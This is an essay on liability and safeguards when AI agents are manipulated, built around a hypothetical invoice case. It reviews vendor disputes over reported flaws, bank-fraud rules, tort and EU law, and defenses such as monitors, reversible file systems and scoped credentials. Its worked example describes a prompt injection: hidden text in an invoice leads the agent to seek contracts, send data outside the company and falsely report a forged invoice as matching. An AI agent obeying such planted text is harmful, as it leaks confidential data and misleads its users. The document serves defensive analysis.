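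The rule can also be hard on victims. If a supplier could have protected itself for $10 by leaving its bank details out of a contract, the supplier would bear that part of the loss. Many people would think this unfair because the supplier never chose to deal with an agent, and saving money overall doesn't answer that objection.

### Cash machines and bank transfers

Banks have faced a similar question when a customer denies making a cash withdrawal but the bank's records show that someone used her card and PIN. In the United States, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund such customers unless the bank could prove fraud by the customer, as Ross Anderson explained in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* in 1993. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault, and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

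Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or workplace, which British banks also took as a sign that customers had been careless. But bank employees who stole cards and PINs usually used them in the victim's neighbourhood too, so theft by staff would have produced the same pattern.

According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, American banks suffered much less fraud than European ones and spent less on security. *Information Security Economics* suggests that the cause was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless. The American rule let some customers cheat, but their false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

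American and British banks differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. British figures were also unreliable while banks were turning complaints away. A minister said in 1992 that errors affected at most two in three million transactions, but the estimate rose to one in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit. Still, the comparison supports Anderson's principle that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system does not suffer from its failure.

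During that lawsuit, the British banks formally accepted that they had to prove a customer had authorised a withdrawal, and that a computer entry showing the use of a card and PIN was not enough. An employer that relies on a log entry reading "approved" is in a similar position, because it chose the system and keeps the records, and the entry doesn't show what the clerk knew.

A more recent British rule protects people who did authorise the payment. Criminals often pose as a bank or a builder and persuade someone to transfer money. Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts, which victims cannot do themselves.

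A bank can refuse a refund if it can prove the customer was grossly negligent, for example because they ignored a specific warning through very serious carelessness. It can't refuse on this ground if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Banks may also deduct up to £100 from a claim, which partly addresses the worry that customers who expect a refund will stop being careful.

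The rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not help a company with a purchasing department. But it shows that the law can treat an approval as genuine and still place most of the cost on someone other than the person who gave it. A similar rule for agents would make the deployer or vendor pay when an attacker deceived an employee, unless the employee had been far more careless than an ordinary person.

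### When vendors say a weakness is the user's to manage

Vendors often say they share responsibility for agent security with their customers, and disputes arise over who is responsible for what. A vendor's threat model describes the attacks the vendor commits to defending against, and the vendor may decline to fix a weakness outside that model.

In February 2026, the browser-security company LayerX reported a flaw that affected 50 Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Claude use other programs and files on a person's computer. Anthropic declined to fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company said that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which extensions to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that an attack would work only on someone who had allowed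 the tools to run without prompts, and advised users to be as careful with extensions as with other third-party software.

Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. He objected that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, yet their makers don't consider themselves responsible when this access leads to harm. He asked for a shared responsibility model that states clearly who answers for each layer.

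Anthropic's comparison with other software is fair to a programmer who installs an extension on a personal machine and understands what it can access. It is less fair to an office worker who could not have learned the danger from the installation page. In a company, the administrator who decides which extensions staff may install can usually judge better than the worker or Anthropic whether the job needs them.

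The dispute between Mindgard, an AI security company, and the coding tool Cursor was about whether users had any choice. Mindgard reported a weakness in December 2025 and published it more than six months later, after Cursor had put out nearly 200 releases without fixing it. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor replied that the report was outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, because customers decide which code, tools and other outside content to bring into their workspace. It also said that the weakness affected only Windows users in narrow circumstances, and that customers could turn on a protective setting. Cursor did take responsibility for not getting back to Mindgard sooner.

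Mindgard argued in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that users cannot be responsible for a decision the software never shows them. Cursor gave no warning and did not ask permission. The protective setting was off by default, and turning it on disabled the AI features people had bought the product for. Mindgard accepted that a vendor may decide which reports to pay for, but said this does not settle whether the vendor should fix the flaw.

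In August 2026, Cursor changed the behaviour after all. The change shows that the vendor could protect every customer with one release. Asking each customer to find and enable a setting would have taken far more work in total and protected fewer people. The change doesn't prove that Cursor was legally liable before it.

Other vendors give similar reasons. VentureBeat described four reports about Anthropic's products. Anthropic declined three and partly fixed the fourth, and VentureBeat concluded that the company treated a user's decision to trust something as the security boundary. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic told him that the mode was working as designed. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he paraphrased Anthropic's position as saying that the mode is a convenience and its classifier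 is a best-effort measure that doesn't guarantee security. Rehberger agreed that a classifier could not provide a firm boundary, and recommended isolating the agent and restricting its network connections.

Disclosing that limit helps a company decide where to run an agent. But a vendor that makes such a mode the default also shapes how most customers will use the agent, and many will never read the caveat. The more a product depends on isolation to be safe, the stronger the case for the vendor to supply isolation by default.

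Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the published policies of 264 AI vendors on receiving reports of security flaws. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses specifically. Among the policies that did, the type of weakness affected whether the vendor would accept a report:

| Weakness | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
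|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules | 3 | 8 |

Vendors were more willing to accept a reported weakness when the report described the harm instead of the AI technique. Someone who found the problem in the invoice case might therefore do better to report that a stranger could obtain confidential contracts than to report a prompt injection.

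The vendors' most common reasons for excluding reports were that the researcher had shown too little harm (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five mentioned results that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two said they could not patch the problem. OpenAI argued that weaknesses in a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. This is a good reason not to pay for every successful trick, but it hardly justifies doing nothing about the product, since a vendor that can't repair the model can still limit what the agent does.

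Piao and colleagues examined written policies, so their figures don't show how vendors handled the reports they received. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, but the company had already patched a flaw involving prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also note that many products run on another company's model, so a report may reach a vendor that cannot fix the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tailoring security guidance to the layers that each party directly controls. If liability were divided the same way, each party would be responsible for its own layers, and vendors could not use "shared responsibility" simply to pass the problem to the customer.

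### Why an employer's liability does not fit an agent neatly

In a threat model, a vendor states what it will defend, but courts decide liability on other grounds. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. English courts ask how closely the wrong was connected with the work. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons did not have to compensate staff after an auditor published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company.

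Vicarious liability fits an AI agent badly because it requires a person who has committed a wrong. An AI agent is not an employee and cannot be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If the clerk in the invoice case acted with reasonable care, the clerk committed no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable. The suppliers would then have to show that somebody else in the company, most likely the administrator, was negligent, or that the company itself failed to run its systems safely.

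Some scholars would treat the agent like an employee, making the company liable whenever the agent does something that would be wrong if a person did it. Suppliers would then not have to identify a careless person. A court would still need a standard for the agent's conduct, and the conduct of a careful clerk is a strange standard for software that reads a month of invoices in minutes and may follow an instruction written in one of them.

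A tribunal in British Columbia took a simpler approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small case it decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after his trip, which contradicted another page on the website. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

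The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. The decision is a sensible answer to a company that tries to blame its own software, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information given directly to a customer, with no attacker or employee involved.

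California's AB 316 takes a similar approach. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much other parties were at fault. In the invoice case, the company could argue in its defence that the vendor's prompt was to blame, but not that the agent chose to send the contracts.

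Nguyen and colleagues explain that Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The law applies only to discrimination suits over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it would not cover a leak of contracts.

Existing law may need less change than these special rules suggest. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI resembles other products more than many scholars believe. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, where the outcome might have been the same whatever the doctor did. He recommends adjusting existing law, for example by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, instead of creating a new system. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from people exposed to it without knowing. The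 company in the invoice case belongs to the first group and its suppliers to the second, which is a reason to give the suppliers more protection.

### Data breaches, oversight and defective products in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the leaked contracts contain personal data, such as the names and bank details of people who trade under their own names. The company that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and it must take security measures that suit the risk. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A clerk who is slow to report a mistake delays these notifications.

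People harmed by a violation of the regulation can claim compensation. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. In a 2023 case over the hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that the controller must show its measures were appropriate, and that it isn't excused merely because a criminal caused the damage. In 2024, the court rejected a similar excuse from the German legal publisher juris, which blamed someone working under its authority for not following its instructions.

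Under these decisions, a company can't avoid a claim simply by showing that an employee clicked "approve" against the rules. It would still have to explain why an agent checking invoices could open every contract.

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively and guard against relying on it too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

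Reconciling invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not cover the agent in the invoice case on either date. A court or regulator might still use them as a guide to what proper oversight involves, and a clerk with no training, time or useful information would fall well short of that. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

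The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation without proving fault. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its cybersecurity and foreseeable uses. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as an attacker's, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. These rules would suit claims about an agent that attackers can predictably manipulate.

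However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A supplier that loses business because a rival saw its prices has suffered none of these. The directive could greatly help someone whose household agent destroys their family photographs, but it would do almost nothing for the companies in the invoice case.

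### Dividing the bill for the invoice case

Suppose first that the company, the vendor and one of the suppliers are all in California, and the supplier loses $100,000 in sales because a competitor obtained its prices. The supplier's best claim is probably against the company for breaking a confidentiality clause in their contract, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If a court did allow a negligence claim, California's AB 316 would prevent the company and the vendor from arguing in their defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

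Leaving the attacker aside, suppose the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the company for the broad role and 30% to the vendor for the vague prompt. It assigns the other 10% to the supplier, which had attached its full price list when the company asked only for a summary. What the supplier receives then depends on the state's rules for turning fault into money, which Nguyen and colleagues set out in their study of mock jurors. The vendor in this example has gone bankrupt:

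| Rule | Supplier collects | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Either defendant can be made to pay for both | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| A victim with any fault receives nothing | $0 | $100,000 |

California uses the second rule for financial losses, so the company would pay $90,000 and could claim $30,000 from a vendor that can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule more widely to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, partly because some mock jurors shifted an AI system's share of the fault to the user or the victim. The rule would protect a victim when jurors shift fault from a wealthy company to a user with no money, but the victim would still lose any share shifted to them, because it is subtracted from the award first.

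The company normally could not make the clerk pay its bill, because California requires employers to cover losses employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

Now suppose the company is in the EU and the contracts include the bank details of 40 self-employed people. If a court values the harm to each of them at €500, the company owes €20,000 under the GDPR unless it can prove that it was in no way responsible. The broad role makes this nearly impossible to prove, whatever the clerk clicked.

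If the vendor's servers handled the data on the company's behalf, the vendor is a "processor" with its own security duties. If a court found that the vendor had breached those duties and shared responsibility for the harm, each person could claim the full €500 from either firm, and whichever firm paid could recover the other's share. Otherwise, the company is liable for the whole €20,000. The supplier that lost sales to a competitor can't recover anything under the GDPR, which protects people's data, not companies' prices. It would have to rely on its contract.

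## Assigning responsibility before an incident

The clerk in the invoice case had to judge the agent's requests without seeing what they would do. A company can avoid this problem when it assigns a security role. It should make someone responsible for the role only if they have the information, time, authority and means to perform it. That person has to explain how they performed the role, and others can fairly blame them if they performed it badly.

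If the holder lacks one of these things, the duty passes to whoever could have supplied it. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility by giving every duty to people who cannot carry it out. For the invoice case, the rule suggests this division:

| Security role | Who holds it | What they need | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access | Administrator | A description of what the agent will read, and a narrow role that is quick to apply | Access that the task did not require |
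| Training the model to resist planted text | Developer | Realistic attacks to test against | Known weaknesses it could have reduced or did not disclose |
| Designing the prompt | Vendor | Control of the harness | Leaving out the recipient, the data or the effect |
| Setting approval rules and usage targets | Manager, as the agent's owner | Security advice, figures on prompts as well as use, and power to restrict or stop the agent | Rules and targets that leave no time for checking |
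| Judging a request | Clerk | An informative prompt, time to read it and a refusal that works | Approving what a careful colleague would have refused |
| Responding to alerts | Security team | Reliable logs and authority to stop the agent | Ignoring or mishandling an alert |
| Reporting a mistake | Anyone who notices one | A simple way to report, and no punishment for honest error | Concealing it |

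The original arrangement fails this test in several rows. The clerk lacked information and probably also time, since there were 61 prompts that day. Nobody had told the administrator that the agent would read outsiders' documents, so whoever requested the connection shares responsibility for the broad role. The manager had no figures on prompts but could have asked for them.

### Why accountable people need discretion

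An argument about government offices supports including authority in the rule. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that people accountable for an outcome need "discretionary space", or room to choose, as well as a wish to avoid punishment. A person in a moral crumple zone can be punished for an outcome without having had that room.

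Civil servants traditionally accept tight limits on what they may decide, and in return they take little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An employer breaks a similar bargain if it reduces a clerk's job to clicking "approve" or "refuse" and still blames the clerk for the outcome. Schmitz and Bryson also note that when software takes over office decisions, discretion tends to move from front-line staff to a few system designers and data analysts. Accountability should move with it, towards the administrator and the vendor in the invoice case.

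By the same argument, the agent cannot be the accountable party. An operator can edit or delete whatever makes a program respond to a penalty, whereas people cannot switch off their dislike of losing a job or going to jail.

Schmitz and Bryson add that accountable people must be able to verify what a system produces. They think this is easily done because someone can check a result without understanding the model. For example, a person can read two documents and confirm that an AI system has correctly marked the points in dispute. This is too optimistic for some work. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who checked an agent's code missed most of its silent defects. Schmitz and Bryson's paper concerns public bodies and reports no experiment, but its point about discretion still applies to any employer that uses sanctions to influence conduct.

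### Approving consequences and plans

A company can follow the rule only if its software gives people what they need. The clerk needs a prompt that doesn't rely on the agent's description, which an attacker's text may have influenced.

Hossain and colleagues take the facts for their prompt from a separate monitor, which works in four steps:

1. It records what the agent actually does. Every new file inherits the history of all the files the agent used to make it, so a report that draws on a contract stays linked to that contract.
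2. Before an action with outside effects, it works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps.
3. It compares the effect with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.
4. The prompt quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect, with links to the evidence. It leaves the user to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

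This prompt led to the fewest unsafe approvals of the four in their experiment. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with this prompt, the same as with a full log.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models, each of which did 120 runs containing an attack and 120 harmless ones:

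| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: attack runs in which harm occurred | 52 | 6 |
| Llama: harmless tasks completed | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen: attack runs in which harm occurred | 58 | 7 |
| Qwen: harmless tasks completed | 110 | 106 |

Blocking prevented nearly nine in ten harmful outcomes, but it also prevented each model from completing four harmless tasks. It was less effective against attacks adapted to the monitor, which caused harm in 12 of 120 runs with the Llama model. When the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every "unknown" action reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

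The monitor also needs a restriction to enforce. It detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when it had one, but only 38% when it didn't. In the invoice case, the clerk asked for a reconciliation and said nothing about where the results could go. An employee can't be expected to think of every restriction, so the manager should set a standing one, such as a ban on sending invoice data outside the company.

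An agent can also reduce the number of prompts by asking the user to approve a whole plan before it begins. NIST mentions these "flight plans" as one possible remedy for consent fatigue, which it compares to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they give plans more thought.

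A plan protects the company only if the harness enforces it. Suppose the clerk approves a plan to read the invoices, compare them with the purchase records and save a report. If the attacker's text leads the agent to search for contracts, the harness can block the search because it was not in the plan. But agents often need another file partway through, so some changes to the plan will still need approval. An attacker will try to make a harmful change look necessary too.

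### Keeping changes reversible

A reviewer can judge an action more easily after seeing its effects, provided nothing is final yet. After studying 290 reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system based on this principle. Its name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent act without asking.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change in a separate layer. The agent sees the change as done, but the real file stays the same until the user accepts the change. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

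Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses the agent and asks the user before allowing access to a sensitive file. The user can save the answer as a lasting rule for that location. The agent cannot finalise its own changes, alter the rules or approve its own requests.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the task. For example, a script copied a project's source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact in all three, and the user could have rejected the changes.

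No users took part in the test, so it doesn't show that anyone would have rejected the unexpected changes. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made these changes easier to spot. A person reviewing hundreds of changed files might accept them all without reading them.

YoloFS also interrupted users less. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. Much of the difference came from letting the agent work freely inside the project folder, where the user could still reverse its changes.

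A purchasing department could apply the same principle to its records. The agent would draft a reconciliation, and the accounts would change only after the clerk accepted it. The clerk would have one finished result to examine and could choose when to do so.

### Narrow access with a named owner

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a user give an agent a signed digital credential that identifies them both and lists what the agent may do. A service that receives the credential can check that it is dealing with an agent, who the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for confirming identity online and granting access, such as letting an app read a user's calendar.

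South and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that books flights. In their design, the booking service stores the user's card and enforces the spending limit. An attacker's text might still change which flight the agent tries to buy, but it could not raise the limit. If the user instead typed the card number into the prompt and told the agent to stay within a budget, the budget would hold only if the agent followed the instruction.

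*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same standards, would prohibit anyone from passing on more permission than they hold. It also recommends time limits and calls for a reliable way to withdraw permission. If the clerk in the invoice case could open every contract, the clerk could still have passed all of that access to the agent under these measures, so somebody would also have needed to choose narrower limits.

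The credential also creates a risk for the clerk. If it names only the person who delegated the task, the clerk's name will be attached to everything the agent does. The company's records should therefore name the administrator who set the limits and the manager who owns the agent, as well as the clerk, and show when permissions changed. The YoloFS log is a useful model because it includes blocked attempts, the user's decisions and every change to the rules. It also keeps changes that the agent later abandoned, so a reviewer can see what went wrong before the agent corrected it.

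Standards for such records are still developing. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed credential format carries a chain of delegation that others can verify cryptographically. If one agent passes work to another, a company may struggle to prove who authorised the final action.

NIST is working on the problem and plans to produce a practice guide. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for advice on how to trace an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation and keep logs that nobody can alter. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital keys that identity and authorisation systems rely on. Booth (2026) continued the work in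 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of comments and a resource hub but not yet the practice guide.

A company can limit its own agents without waiting for that guide. The unfinished standards matter more when agents from different companies work together.

### Scapegoats, speed, small firms and leaks

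Named owners are easy to find after an incident, so they are easy to blame. A company could name a junior employee as the owner of twenty agents and then dismiss that person after the first leak. The rule offers some protection, because the company would first have to show that the owner had the information, time, authority and means to do the job, but a dishonest company could falsify that record. One check is to ask whether any owner has refused a request for access or stopped an agent, and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has, or if those who did were punished, the owners may not have the authority the company claims they have.

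Safeguards also take time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about twice as long over the most informative prompt as over the plainest, and they found it more demanding. But a company that blocks clear violations automatically and lets reversible actions proceed will have fewer prompts to show. The clerk would spend less time in total if the number fell from 61 a day to below 30:

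61 × 16.3 seconds ≈ 30 × 33.2 seconds

The software itself adds little delay. The monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, and YoloFS read and wrote files at almost normal speed. Narrow access is more disruptive, because an agent will sometimes stop when it can't open a file it legitimately needs. A company has to accept some of these interruptions, but it can reduce them by making temporary access quick to request.

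Small firms have less choice. A company with ten employees can't rewrite a vendor's prompt, and although YoloFS is free, it runs only on Linux and someone has to install it. NIST plans to build its examples from commercially available products, which may help, but someone will still have to configure them. This objection is largely right, and is a reason to expect more of vendors. Under the rule, a small firm is responsible for the choices it can make, such as whether to connect the agent to its contracts at all, but not for the design of a prompt it can't change. If a product offers only full access or none, the safe choice may be not to use it for that task.

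Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reversible designs cannot recover data that has left the company. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they studied. A company has to prevent leaks by restricting what the agent can read and where it can send data. It can also hold the agent's messages to outsiders for an hour so that someone can cancel them. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the messages during that hour and the agent has no other way to send data.

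### The invoice case under the new arrangement

Suppose the company makes these changes and the attacker sends the same invoice:

1. The manager now owns the agent. A standing restriction forbids sending invoice data outside the company, and the weekly figures include the number of prompts each person answers.
2. The clerk asks for the monthly reconciliation. The agent receives access to that month's invoices and the purchase records until the end of the day.
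3. The agent reads the attacker's invoice and follows the hidden text. It tries to open the contracts, but the access system refuses and alerts the security team.
4. The agent tries to send the outside address the invoices and purchase records it can read. The monitor recognises a violation and blocks the message.
5. The security team stops the agent, removes the invoice and warns the clerk, who discards the draft reconciliation.

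The contracts stay safe even though the model has been manipulated and the clerk hasn't noticed, so the company no longer depends on the clerk getting the 61st decision of the day right.

The monitor might still miss the violation at step 4. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, about 12% as many attack runs ended in harm with blocking as without it. Suppose the monitor misses 12% of such messages, and the harness asks the clerk to approve any message that the monitor doesn't block. With the best prompt, people approved 24% of unsafe requests, so it is tempting to put the chance of a leak at 0.12 × 0.24, or about 3%. But the warning in that prompt comes from the same monitor, which has just missed the danger. If the clerk does no better than people who saw the plainest prompt, who approved 55%, the chance is higher:

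0.12 × 0.55 ≈ 7%

The leak would then contain a month of invoices and the purchase records, including suppliers' prices and some bank details. The company could reduce this risk further by giving the reconciliation agent no way to send messages outside the company, since the task doesn't require any.

The attacker could aim for a payment instead of a leak. Hidden text might lead the agent to report that a forged invoice matches a genuine order. No data would leave the company, and the false match would look like the result the clerk had asked for. The clerk might accept it, much as agents accepted damage in three of the YoloFS tasks for a similar reason. Ordinary software that compares each invoice with the purchase records could catch the mismatch, and a second person could check large payments before they go out.

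If data leaks, the company must still tell its suppliers and answer to them. The vendor would have to explain why its monitor missed the message, and the manager would have to explain why an agent that checks invoices could send messages. The clerk would have to explain the approval only if the prompt had given a careful person reason to refuse.
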